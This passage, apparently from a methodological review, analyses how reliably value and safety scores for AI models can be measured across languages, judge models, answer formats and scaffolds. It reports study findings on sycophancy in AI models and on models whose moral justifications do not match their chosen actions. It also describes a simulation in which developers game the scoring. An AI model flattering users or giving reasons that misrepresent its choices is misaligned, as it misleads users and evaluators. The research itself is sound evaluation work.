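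Sauter and Schirmer also examined whether context changed the models' answers most on the same dilemmas where it changed people's answers most. The correlations ranged from −0.33 to 0.61, and they conclude that a model can agree with people on the original dilemmas without reacting to context as they do. The survey is too small to firmly support this conclusion. If the participants were evenly divided among the four versions, about 33 people answered each version of a dilemma. The standard error of a single dilemma's shift would then be about 12 points, roughly as large as the average shift. Even a model that reacted exactly like the general population would show only a modest correlation with such noisy estimates.

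### Language as a facet

Translation can introduce errors, and the same scenario may also mean something different to speakers of another language. For example, paying an official for a permit is a different act where officials routinely withhold permits from people who don't pay. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) tested whether models' moral judgments reflect such differences. He hypothesized that people who live with corrupt or unreliable institutions leave traces of this experience in their language, and that models learn these traces from text. He had six models rate how acceptable an action was on a scale from 1 to 5, in nine languages including Danish and Bengali.

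A first preregistered study, with 48,128 ratings, used scenarios that named the institutional problem openly and found no support for the hypothesis. In a second preregistered study, Powdthavee compared 15 such explicit scenarios with 15 ambiguous versions that left the state of the institutions unclear, and with nine scenarios about private matters such as deceiving a friend. For each scenario, he averaged the ratings in each of the nine languages and calculated the standard deviation of those averages.

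Powdthavee's main prediction was that languages would differ more on the ambiguous versions than on the explicit ones. They did, but not significantly (p = 0.086). Languages did differ significantly more on the ambiguous scenarios than on the private ones (p = 0.007), a comparison he had specified in advance as secondary. Across all nine languages, differences in moral judgment on the ambiguous scenarios were not significantly correlated with differences in institutional quality (r = 0.16, p = 0.21). The correlation rose to 0.52 when he left out Chinese, but he decided to do so after seeing the data. The evidence for the institutional explanation is therefore weak.

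The way the scenarios were translated could be a simpler explanation for part of the result. GPT-4o, one of the models under test, translated them. The explicit and private scenarios had two versions in each language, one direct and one more natural, but the ambiguous ones had only the direct version. If the averages combine both versions, peculiarities of a single translation partly cancel out in the explicit and private scenarios but not in the ambiguous ones. The ambiguous scenarios would then show larger differences between languages even if the languages themselves had no effect.

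The standard deviations for the ambiguous scenarios ranged from 0.04 to 0.34 points. Even the highest is modest on a five-point scale, and all of them include sampling and translation noise. They also come from averages over six models, so if one model became stricter in Hindi and another more permissive, the two changes would largely cancel out.

One exploratory comparison suggests that model, language and situation interact. On Mandarin scenarios about institutions, the Chinese model DeepSeek gave lower ratings than four American models. A random rating from the American models would be higher than a random one from DeepSeek about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 52% for the English versions, and there was no significant difference on Mandarin scenarios about private matters. Powdthavee attributes the pattern to political content moderation. However, the statistical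 test treats 600 ratings from DeepSeek as independent, although they concern at most 30 scenarios, so the result might not hold for new scenarios.

### A design for estimating the language components

Powdthavee's standard deviations and the correlations in *Utility Engineering* are not variance components, so they do not establish the size of a general language effect on value scores or of the interaction between model and language. Three problems prevent estimating these effects, and more data of the same kind would not solve them.

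| Problem | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One translation per language | An unfortunate word choice looks like an effect of the language | Several independent translators per language |
| Language and culture change together | Danish prompts may suggest Danish institutions | Every language combined with every country named in the scenario |
| Few languages, some closely related | The average over them may not represent other languages | More languages from different families |

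The second remedy would include a scenario in Danish about a Bangladeshi official and one in Bengali about a Danish official. If the ratings depend on the official's country, the model is reacting to the setting, and if they depend on the language of the prompt, the language itself makes a difference.

A study of manageable size could give 30 situations in ten languages to 12 models, with three translators per language and two runs per prompt. For the language in which the researchers wrote the situations, three people would paraphrase them independently. The study needs 900 texts and 21,600 answers, less than 2% of the number that Trhlik and colleagues collected. Translators are nested within languages, and models and situations are crossed with everything else. With *l* for language and *t* for translator, the relative error variance for a claim about models in all languages is

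σ²_δ = σ²_ms/n_s + σ²_ml/n_l + σ²_mt/(n_l n_t) + σ²_msl/(n_s n_l) + σ²_mst/(n_s n_l n_t) + σ²_r/(n_s n_l n_t n_r)

Translators need a separate term because their effects can otherwise be mistaken for effects of language. Suppose σ²_m is 0.20, σ²_ml is 0.02 and σ²_mt is 0.06. A study with one translator per language cannot separate the last two, so it would estimate the interaction between model and language at 0.08, four times its true size. A company that uses only Hindi can treat language as fixed and count σ²_ml as signal, but σ²_mt is still error. Even with unlimited situations, the reliability of its measurements could not exceed 0.22/0.28 = 0.79 with one translation, or 0.22/0.24 = 0.92 with three.

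The study would estimate the model-by-language interaction, σ²_ml, more precisely than the shift common to all models, σ²_l. With ten languages, it has 11 × 9 = 99 degrees of freedom for σ²_ml but only nine for σ²_l, and adding models would not increase the nine. Researchers who want to compare models can therefore start with a moderate number of languages, but they would need many more to estimate how much language in general changes the level of value scores.

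## Answer format and the choice of judge

A value score also depends on how the researcher collects and scores the answer. She can ask a model to rate the importance of caring for strangers, make it choose between care and achievement, or have it write advice that a judge then scores. Answer format is therefore a facet, usually a fixed one because there are only a few formats and their scores have different units. Averaging a rating of 5 out of 7 with a 70% rate of choosing care wouldn't be meaningful, so researchers normally estimate the variance components separately for each format.

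Judges are easier to treat as a random facet, since many models could serve as the judge. The scores a language model gives can also vary with the wording of its instructions and by chance.

### Leniency and disagreement

In the following invented example, three judges score the replies of three models for care on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
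| Judge 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Judge 2 is one point stricter than judge 1, but both put the models in the same order. This difference in leniency does not affect comparisons between models if the same judge scores all of them. It matters if a company requires a score of at least 5, because model B passes with judge 1 and fails with judge 2. Judge 3 is as lenient as judge 1 but ranks the models in the opposite order.

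The variance due to leniency is σ²_j, where *j* stands for judge. Disagreement has three parts. A judge may score one model's replies higher in every situation, perhaps because it likes their style (σ²_mj). It may be strict about certain situations whichever model replies (σ²_sj). It may also score particular replies unusually high or low (σ²_msj). If n_j judges score all the replies, they add σ²_mj/n_j + σ²_msj/(n_s n_j) to the relative error variance. Adding situations reduces only the second term, so using a single judge sets a ceiling on reliability, as using a single wording does. If σ²_m is 0.20 and σ²_mj is 0.05, the ceiling is 0.80 with one judge and 0.92 with three.

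### Ratings and pairwise choices

Messing compared two formats for judging political ideology. Four language models wrote replies to prompts on five dimensions of ideology, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as judges. In one format, the judges rated how conservative a reply was from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose between two texts, A and B. Each format had 150 items, five wordings of the judge's instructions, three temperatures and eight repetitions, which makes 54,000 judgements per format across the three judges. The variance in single scores broke down as follows.

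| Source | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Items, within each dimension of ideology | 72.4% | 13.1% |
| Item × judge | 12.8% | 29.7% |
| Judge | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Item × wording | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| Residual noise | 9.1% | 31.4% |

With ratings, most of the variance comes from the texts. A five-point scale can show that one text is slightly conservative and another extremely so, and the judges mostly agreed on these differences. A choice records only A or B, so its total variance follows from how often the judges choose each. They chose A 34% of the time, which gives a variance of 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.22. Any of this variance that doesn't come from consistent differences between items must come from the judges, the wording or chance.

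Depending on the wording and temperature, Claude Haiku chose A 5% to 15% of the time, GPT-4o 22% to 34% and Gemini 55% to 71%. The differences between these judges alone have a variance of about 0.05, roughly a fifth of the total, and probably have little to do with ideology. In a pilot study, the judges had chosen the second text about 81% of the time. Messing then balanced the order of the texts and adjusted for position, but the rate fell only to 66%. Much of the judge component under pairwise choice therefore seems to be a preference for the first or second text.

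The two formats also differ in more than the type of answer, as Messing acknowledges. Each item is a single text when the judge rates and a pair of texts when the judge chooses. If two texts are almost equally conservative, the judge will choose between them inconsistently even if it could rate each one reliably. The change from 72.4% to 13.1% therefore does not isolate the effect of replacing a scale with a choice.

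In Messing's simulations, pairwise choice even did better than ratings under some conditions. When simulated judges bunched their ratings in the middle of the scale or used the scale differently from one another, ratings recovered the true order less well, while pairwise choices were hardly affected. But he added the same amount of random noise to both formats. Pairwise choice may be the better format if the researcher can eliminate position preferences, which Messing did not manage with these three judges.

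### Items as signal or as error

Whether a large item component is desirable depends on the object of measurement. It is signal for a researcher who wants to order texts by how conservative they are. If we count the last row of the table and both interactions as error, a single rating has a reliability of 72.4/(72.4 + 12.8 + 2.8 + 9.1) = 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.17 for a single choice between two texts.

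If the researcher wants to estimate a model's average position, differences between its replies count as error, because other prompts would have produced other replies. The format that scores individual texts more dependably can therefore still require many texts. Messing projects that doubling the number of items would reduce the variance of the average by 39.4% with ratings and 42.2% with choices. Using one judge instead of three would raise the variance by 23.1% with ratings and 101% with choices. These projections exclude the judges' general leniency and include only the disagreement that no longer averages out.

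Each rated item is one model's reply to one prompt, so the item component combines differences between models, differences between prompts, their interaction and the randomness in the model's reply. It therefore does not measure differences between models alone. Similarly, item-by-judge disagreement combines σ²_mj, σ²_sj and σ²_msj. A researcher who wants to rank models needs to separate these sources of variance by entering model and situation as two facets. The wordings and repetitions in these data also belong to the judges, so they do not show how the tested models react to rephrased questions.

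### Safety verdicts on two scales

Messing also had three judges classify replies as safe or unsafe. The replies came from four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers hazards such as hate speech and self-harm. After he left out three refusals, 141 replies remained. The judges rated 94% of them safe and disagreed mostly about the few borderline cases.

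Item-by-judge disagreement made up about 44% of the variance in single verdicts on the probability scale and 87% on the log-odds scale. Both figures come from the same verdicts. They differ because of how the log-odds scale handles answers that never change. Each judge classified each reply 120 times. If one judge says "safe" every time and another says "unsafe" every time, their probabilities differ by 1, the largest possible difference, but their log-odds can differ by almost any amount because the data place no upper limit on the gap. The residual variance is fixed at 3.29 by convention, so a wider gap increases the share of variance due to disagreement.

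In the published results, the residual is only 1.8% of the total on the log-odds scale, so the total variance must be about 183 and the item-by-judge variance about 159, a standard deviation of 12.6. A shift of one standard deviation would raise a probability of 50% to more than 99.999%. The item-by-judge share of 87% therefore mainly reflects how consistently each judge repeated its own verdicts, and does not mean that judges disagreed about 87% of the replies. In the pairwise ideology data, where choices were less one-sided, the item-by-judge share was almost the same on both scales (37.8% and 37.5%, excluding the judge component).

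Both percentages come from the first version of the paper, from April 2026, and refer to single verdicts. In the current version, Messing instead breaks down the variance of the average, meaning the overall percentage of safe replies. Differences in leniency between judges account for 43.8% of this variance, differences between items for 20.8%, item-by-judge disagreement for 16.7% and the interaction between wording and judge for 12.4%. The 43.8% for leniency is easy to confuse with the earlier 44% for disagreement.

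Leniency matters more in the average than in single verdicts because averaging divides item-by-judge variance by 141 × 3 = 423 but divides the variance due to leniency only by 3. The published shares imply that leniency makes up less than 1% of the variance in single verdicts. A researcher who looked only at single verdicts might therefore ignore it, although it is the largest source of uncertainty about the safety rate.

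### Why more items can make intervals less trustworthy

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of studies. Messing simulated studies that each used one wording, one judge and one temperature, and calculated the standard error in the usual way, by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of items. The true value was the average over all wordings, judges and temperatures. The interval contained it in 45% of the simulated studies with 20 items, but in only 5% of those with 2,000.

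The particular wording, judge and temperature shift all scores in a study by the same amount, and adding items does not reduce this shift. In the simulation, the shift's variance was 0.015 for each of the three sources plus 0.006 for their interactions, so its standard deviation was √0.051 = 0.23. The usual standard error was about 0.08 with 20 items and 0.008 with 2,000. More items therefore narrow the interval around a value that is typically off by 0.23. Using three wordings and accounting for their variance raised coverage to about 52%. Adding three judges raised it to about 84%, and adding three temperatures brought it to the intended level.

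Messing chose three shifts of similar size to make each step visible, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism. He also checked 45 combinations of wording, temperature and judge (or, for MMLU, tested model) in real data.

| Data | Usual standard error too small by | Coverage of usual intervals | Coverage when all sources count |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU knowledge questions | 57% | 93% | 93% |
| Safety verdicts | 43% | 80% | 93% |
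| Ideology ratings | 41% | 49% | 93% |

The usual intervals did well on knowledge questions, which have an answer key and need no judge, but not on the two subjective tasks. Coverage would probably be lower with new items, because every combination used the same items as the average it was meant to match. In another test, with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' replies, the usual intervals had the intended coverage with 100 comparisons but only 79% coverage with 2,000.

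### What the extra judgements cost

For the safety verdicts, Messing calculated the cost and projected standard error of 360 designs. The starting point was 141 items with one wording, one judge and one run.

| Design | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer items, more judges | Same | 9% lower |
| 141 items, three wordings, three judges, one run | 9 times | 49% lower |
| 141 items, five wordings, three judges, eight runs | 120 times | A further 5% lower |

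Nine times as many judgements lower the standard error by less than the 67% expected if all errors were independent, because the items stay the same. Spending the same money on nine times as many items, with one wording and one judge, would lower it much less, by only about a tenth according to rough arithmetic from the published shares. Wording is worth varying here even though it had almost no effect on average, because a rephrased instruction made some judges stricter and others more lenient.

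A pilot study can often identify the most important source of variance cheaply. For the ideology data, Messing repeated the analysis with 30 items, three wordings and five runs, which cost $16 per format instead of $75. The main components ranked in the same order as in the full study. The projected final variance was within 5.8% for pairwise choices but 25.5% too low for ratings. Since the pilot used a subset of the full data, projections for a new study could be less accurate.

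### Seven judges for the same texts

Three judges are too few to estimate how much judges in general differ. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) used seven models as judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each model scored management's answers to analysts' questions in 1,946 earnings calls, where companies discuss their results. The thirteen measures included sentiment, political risk and aspects of corporate culture such as integrity and respect. All models received the same definitions, scales and instructions, and ran at temperature zero.

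On average, 34.4% of the variance in scores came from differences between texts that the models agreed on, 33.4% from how lenient each model was overall, and 32.2% from the residual, which is mostly disagreement about particular texts. Those agreed differences between texts accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores but only 13% in integrity scores. This matters for value scores because rating a reply for honesty or benevolence is more like rating integrity than rating sentiment.

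A more precise rule did not improve agreement. For one measure, the models had to count specific expressions, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the number of words. Only 4% of the variance in this ratio came from the texts. Language models often count inaccurately, so this result may not apply to rules that require no arithmetic. The models also agreed no more often when both reported high confidence.

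Based on the average shares, the reliability of ranking texts is 34.4/(34.4 + 32.2) = 0.52 with one judge and 0.88 with seven. For the level of the scores, where differences in judges' leniency also count as error, reliability is 0.34 with one judge and 0.79 with seven. Boustanifar and Mansouri calculated these coefficients for each measure and found that seven judges reached 0.80 for rankings on ten of the thirteen measures, but for levels on only five. They used inexpensive models, as most researchers do when scoring thousands of texts. Newer and more capable models disagreed less, but still substantially.

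When Messing replaced his original judges with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, item-by-judge disagreement rose from 23.8% to 60.6% of the variance, and the share due to items fell from 49.8% to 17.2%. With only three judges, a single unusual one could have caused this change, but researchers still can't assume that the strongest available models will agree.

### When to average over judges and when to fix one

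Averaging over judges is the better choice when a claim should hold for any competent judge, such as the claim that one model's advice shows more care than another's. It reduces both leniency differences and disagreement, and it can bring scores closer to human judgement. Messing tested this on 50 replies about state institutions that nine people had also classified for propaganda. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised agreement with the human majority from 76.3% to 80.2%. Agreement was 100% for the third of replies with the most consistent scores, but only 54.6% for the least consistent third. A researcher with a limited budget for human raters could therefore send them the replies on which the judges disagree.

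A panel of judges also makes it harder for developers to exploit the scoring. In one of Messing's simulations, a developer who submitted ten versions of a model and reported only the best gained 0.26 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Using several judges and wordings reduced this kind of advantage by up to 46%.

An average is only useful if the judges are measuring roughly the same thing. In the pairwise ideology data, the average rate of choosing A was 34%, but none of the three judges came close to that rate in all its settings. Even intervals that counted every source of variance covered this average only 31% of the time. The researcher should find out why the judges differ and correct the procedure before averaging. Averaging also doesn't remove any bias that all the judges share. A simple average gives each judge the same weight, although *Who can we trust?* (2026) points out that judges vary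 considerably in how well they perform on different tasks.

Fixing one judge makes sense when the claim is about that judge's scores. For example, a company that uses a particular model to filter replies in its product may want to know how often the model will flag one. A single judge is also defensible if its scores agree well with those of human raters on the value in question and the alternatives' scores do not. Using one judge to track changes over time is reasonable too, provided that its version and instructions stay the same. A researcher who uses one judge should describe the result as a score from that judge and have at least two others score a random subset of the replies. If the models' order changes with the judge, the researcher should use a panel of judges to rank them, even if the test contains many situations.

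## What a reliability coefficient leaves uncertain

A reliability coefficient for a value test depends on the estimated variance between models, and most studies include too few models to estimate that variance well. If the models are independent of one another and their scores are normally distributed, the chi-squared distribution gives the size of the uncertainty. With k models, the 95% interval for the mean square between models runs from

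(k − 1) × estimate / χ²(97.5%) to (k − 1) × estimate / χ²(2.5%)

where the χ² values are percentiles for k − 1 degrees of freedom. For five models they are 11.14 and 0.484, so the interval extends from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate.

This makes the reliability estimate uncertain, because Eρ² for the average scores equals 1 minus the ratio of the residual mean square to the mean square for models. An estimate of 0.80 means that the mean square for models is five times the residual mean square. The last column of the table assumes that the study has enough situations to estimate the residual mean square precisely.

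| Models | Interval for the mean square, as a multiple of the estimate | Interval for a reliability estimated at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 | 0.44 to 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.50 to 2.9 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.58 to 2.1 | 0.65 to 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.70 to 1.6 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

With five models, the interval includes zero whenever the estimated reliability is below about 0.64. Adding situations can raise the reliability, but it adds no degrees of freedom for models. The variance between models, which a researcher needs to plan any other test, therefore stays almost as uncertain as before.

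### Models from the same family

Models from one company often share training data and methods, and some share base weights, the parameters produced by the first and longest stage of training. Such models are not independent. Suppose a study tests three models from each of two companies, and models from the same company have identical universe scores. The formula for six models gives an interval from 0.39 to 6.0 times the estimate. But the study has only two independent objects, and therefore one degree of freedom, which gives an interval from 0.2 to about 1,000 times the estimate.

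Real families are less uniform, but the problem affects large studies too. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 models from eight families on conversations about emotional support. If the 49 models were independent, the interval for the mean square would run from 0.70 to 1.6 times the estimate. If models differed only between families, it would run from 0.44 to 4.1 times the estimate. The appropriate interval lies between these two, depending on how similar the models within a family are.

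Related models also make the estimated variance too small on average. If the universe scores of related models correlate at 0.8 and those of unrelated models at zero, the average correlation over the 15 pairs in the six-model study is 6 × 0.8/15 = 0.32, so the expected estimate is 68% of the variance in a wider population of unrelated models.

A researcher with enough model families can treat family as a facet, with models nested within it, and estimate the variance between families separately from the variance between models in the same family. With fewer families, she can at least repeat the analysis, leaving out one model or family at a time. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) left out each model in turn and also compared two models with the same base weights. If the reliability changes greatly when one model is left out, the coefficient mostly reflects how that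 model differs from the rest.

### Five models, 60,112 evaluations

In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (March 2026, revised in October), David Gringras tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on four safety benchmarks. The benchmarks cover social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Gringras ran each model in four ways: directly, with a scaffold for step-by-step reasoning and simple tools, with a second call that criticizes the first answer, and with "map-reduce", which splits a question into parts and combines the partial answers. This produced 60,112 scored evaluations.

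The reliability analysis treats benchmarks and ways of running the models as random facets. It includes only five models, because an older version of Gemini had answered the sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro. The generalizability coefficient for a model's average safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

The estimated standard deviation of the models' universe scores is about 2.6 percentage points, and the coefficient of 0.251 implies a standard error of about 4.5 points for a model's average. Most of the error comes from the interaction between model and benchmark, whose variance is about ten times the variance between models, by rough arithmetic from the published figures. This is why Gringras projects a reliability of 0.51 for a design with twelve benchmarks and eight ways of running each model. The projection uses the same five models, so it is no more certain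 than the original coefficient.

The interval comes from a bootstrap that drew five models with replacement 10,000 times. Each draw contains only 3.4 different models on average, so the interval is a rough approximation. About 18% of the draws gave a reliability above 0.70. Gringras also repeated the analysis with different data and methods.

| Analysis | Reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
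| Main analysis, five models | 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.88 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 |
| Before the exclusion of faulty records | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 |
| Restricted maximum likelihood, six models | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 |

The excluded records made up about 4% of the data, but including them lowers the estimate to zero. With so few models, a few unusual averages can determine the result.

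Gringras concludes that the evidence does not justify using a single composite safety score to decide whether to release a model, and recommends reporting every combination of benchmark and scaffold separately. He does not claim to have shown that the reliability is zero, and the interval includes values most researchers would call good. The individual benchmarks can also be reliable even if the composite's reliability is low. A model can be both unbiased and sycophantic, for example, so the four benchmarks can rank the models differently even if each ranking is accurate.

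A composite score can also change little when one of its parts changes a lot. Huang and colleagues use "advice restraint" to mean not rushing to give advice when the user wants to be heard. They found that GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on this dimension, on a scale from 1 to 10, but only 0.32 points lower on the average of all nine dimensions.

### Conditions that a study did not vary

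A reliability coefficient accounts only for the sources of error that the study varied. Gringras held the answer format constant within each benchmark in the reliability analysis, but examined it in a separate experiment in which five models answered 220 matched questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
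| Sycophancy (share of non-sycophantic answers) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the gaps of about 5 to 20 points reflect differences in both format and scoring method. Gringras therefore does not interpret them as changes in the models' underlying safety.

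The format also affected the order of the models. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored highest in multiple-choice form and Claude Opus 4.6 in open-ended form. Applying the method of the three-model table to the five models' published sycophancy rates gives a variance of about 198 squared percentage points between models and about 79 for the interaction between model and format. A score from one format would therefore have a reliability of about 198/(198 + 79) = 0.71 as a measure of sycophancy across formats, however many questions it included. This estimate is rough because there are only five models and the interaction includes some sampling noise, but the main reliability analysis has no term for the interaction.

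### When the models resemble one another

Reliability can be low even if a test measures every model precisely, as the example with close relatives of one model showed. This is more likely when scores are near the top of the scale, because there is little room for models to differ. For example, the leading models averaged 9.60 out of 10 on safety in the emotional-support conversations that Huang and colleagues studied.

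Low reliability makes it hard to rank such models, but a company may only want to know whether a model scores at least 9. If the standard error were 0.1, a model that scored 9.60 would pass by six standard errors, even though the test could hardly distinguish it from its competitors.

When models score close to the top of the scale, they may be about equally safe, or the situations may be too easy to reveal their differences. The coefficient is the same in both cases. More situations of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, but harder ones might, because equally safe models should still score close together.

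A coefficient from one group of models may also not apply to another. Research on essay scoring has found such differences between groups of people. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* cites a study by Wilson and colleagues, who found that a reliability of 0.90 required two essay topics per type of writing for most pupils but four or five for those who struggled with writing. It also notes that the American standards for educational and psychological testing call for standard errors at several score levels, unless there is evidence that the error is constant. Value tests could likewise report a standard error for each model, so that a model with erratic answers would not appear as precisely measured as more consistent ones.

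### Percentages of variance

A statement such as "wording accounts for 10% of the variance" depends on which wordings the researcher chose. Doubling the distance of each condition's effect from the average quadruples the variance component, because variance is calculated from squared distances. In the following invented example, the researcher varies the tone of the prompt. All other sources together have a variance of 0.90, including 0.20 from differences between models.

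| Tones in the study | Variance due to tone | Share due to tone | Share due to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as far apart | 0.025 | 3% | 22% |
| Original choice | 0.10 | 10% | 20% |
| Twice as far apart | 0.40 | 31% | 15% |

The models are the same in every row, but their share of the variance falls from 22% to 15% because the tones become more extreme. The persona studies had the same problem, since some of their personas described opposite levels of ADHD symptoms and others had little bearing on the trait.

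In Gringras's data, a single condition greatly affects how the sources of variance compare. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in safety verdicts (η²). The scaffold, or way of running the models, explained only 0.5%, about 33 times less. The average safety rates were 75.9% when the models answered directly, 75.1% with the step-by-step scaffold, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Without map-reduce, the scaffold's share would have been about 0.01%, according to rough arithmetic from these averages, and the benchmark would have appeared to matter more than a thousand times as much. The choice of benchmarks affects the comparison in the same way, because the sycophancy questions have a much lower average than the other three sets.

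In 1975 the psychologist Stephen Golding criticized percentages of this kind in the debate over whether people's behaviour depends more on their personality or on the situation. The percentages depend on how much the people and situations in a study vary, so they cannot establish which matters more in general. For example, studying very different people in similar situations will make personality look more important.

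Researchers often respond by reporting the components as standard deviations in the units of the scale. In the invented example, the standard deviation due to tone rises from 0.32 to 0.63 points when the tones are twice as far apart, while the standard deviation between models stays at 0.45. Readers can compare these figures with the smallest difference that matters for their purpose. In Gringras's study, map-reduce lowered the average safety rate by 7.3 percentage points, and one model's rate on one benchmark varied by up to 47.5 points across the four ways of running the model. Readers could not infer either figure from a variance share of 0.5%.

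Scale units prevent one facet's spread from changing the figures for the others, but each facet's own component depends on the chosen conditions, so the component for tone still quadruples. If the conditions are few and deliberately chosen, as scaffolds and tones usually are, the researcher should therefore list the average for each one. A variance component is more useful when she has sampled the conditions from a larger set, for example by asking several people to paraphrase a question.

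Even without any real effect, a percentage can look substantial. If a table with three models and four situations contained only random numbers, η² for situations would average 3/11, or 27%. Variance components correct for this on average, but no longer do so once negative estimates become zero. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* argues that a variance share means nothing until the reader knows what the same calculation gives for data without the effect in question. The study concerns preferences between outcomes, and its main measure is

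σ²_mio / (σ²_mio + σ²_mo)

where *i* stands for the instrument and *o* for the outcome. The component σ²_mo reflects orderings of outcomes that are specific to a model and stay the same across instruments, while σ²_mio reflects changes in a model's ordering from one instrument to another. A value near 1 would mean that the preferences belong to a particular pairing of model and instrument. To judge a value of, say, 0.3, a researcher can simulate data with σ²_mio set to zero and run the same analysis on them. If the simulated data often give 0.3 too, the result is no evidence of an instrument effect.

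### Dependable scores that measure something else

Reliability limits how strongly a score can correlate with any other measure. Two measures with unrelated errors cannot have a correlation higher than the square root of either one's reliability. A value score with a reliability of 0.81 can therefore have a correlation of up to 0.90 with models' behavior in real use. But the correlation could also be zero, because any consistent difference between models counts as signal, whether or not it reflects the intended value.

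Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six well-known moral dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. A judge model assigned each explanation the models gave to one of the six stages in Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. At stage 1 people reason about avoiding punishment, at stage 4 about laws and social order, and at stage 6 about universal principles. The judge placed 86% of the more than 600 explanations in stages 5 and 6, which the researchers estimate describe about 20% of people. Every model had an intraclass correlation above 0.90 across the dilemmas.

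Kasat and colleagues treat the models' consistency as a reason for doubt, although 0.90 would be excellent as a reliability coefficient. People tend to reason at different stages in different dilemmas, whereas these models used the language of rights and principles almost everywhere. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training rewards this language and that models learn to produce it without the reasoning it normally expresses. They also found that some models justified their answers at stage 5 or 6 but chose actions that fit stage 3 or 4.

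The mismatch between reasons and actions is stronger evidence than the consistency of the reasons, because a person with settled principles would also give similar reasons in different dilemmas. A language model also has no obvious need to pass through the stages of human development. But the mismatch occurred in only some of the models, and overall the stated reasons and the choices were clearly associated (Cramér's V was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model reasons morally.

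The coefficient is also hard to interpret as a sign that the explanations were alike. An intraclass correlation is high when the objects being measured differ by more than the error, but the average stage varied only from 5.28 to 5.61 across dilemmas and from 5.00 to 6.00 across models. This narrow range is more direct evidence of similarity. It would also arise if the judge model recognized the stages mainly by their vocabulary, in which case the scores would reliably measure style.

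An earlier study found a similar problem in personality questionnaires. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested whether models contradict themselves on items with opposite meanings, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". They reversed the scores on the second kind of item and calculated

agreement bias = average score on normal items − average score on reversed items

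On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to both an item and its reversed version scores 4 on the first and 6 − 4 = 2 on the second, so its agreement bias is 4 − 2 = 2. The average bias for about a million people was close to zero, compared with 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The bias may be smaller in current models than in these older models, but checking for it requires only a few reversed items.

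If all the items for a value point in the same direction, a stable tendency to agree raises the value score in every situation and every run. Differences between models in this tendency then add to σ²_m and increase the reliability. Centring the scores, as in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, removes a tendency that affects all values equally, but it doesn't help if a model agrees more readily with some kinds of statement than with others.

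Sühr and colleagues also had models answer a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different personas. People's answers to this questionnaire form five groups, one for each of five personality traits. The models' answers did not, so an "extraversion" score may not measure the same thing in a model as in a person. A similar test for values would check whether neighbouring and opposing values in Schwartz's circle are related in models as they are in people. Rozen and colleagues' finding of consistent patterns suggests that value questionnaires may do better on such a test, at least under some prompts.

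Agreement between judges does not establish validity either. Huang and colleagues applied their scales to 74 real conversations in which one person supported another. One judge model's scores correlated with those of three others at 0.75 to 0.85, but the judges' combined scores correlated at only about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings. Part of the gap must come from the participants, since people agree only moderately about the quality of such conversations. The high agreement shows that the judges apply similar standards, but these may not be the standards that matter to the person seeking help.

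### Refusals and unreadable answers

Scores missing because of refusals are rarely a random sample. Models tend to refuse on contentious subjects, where their answers might differ most from their usual ones. Repeating the questions does not recover the scores when a model refuses every time, as Llama 3.1-8B did on homosexuality and abortion.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 situations on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging 5, and refuses the other 20. The average over all 100 situations could be as low as 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 or as high as 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4. A confidence interval of 5 ± 0.3 calculated from the 80 answers covers only the uncertainty from sampling situations. The true uncertainty is considerably larger, unless the researcher has reason to believe that the refused situations resemble the answered ones.

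When models refuse different situations, their averages cover different sets, and an apparent difference in values may only reflect which situations each model answered. Using only the situations that all models answered makes the comparison fair but narrows the universe to uncontroversial questions. A single model that refuses often can remove most of the controversial situations.

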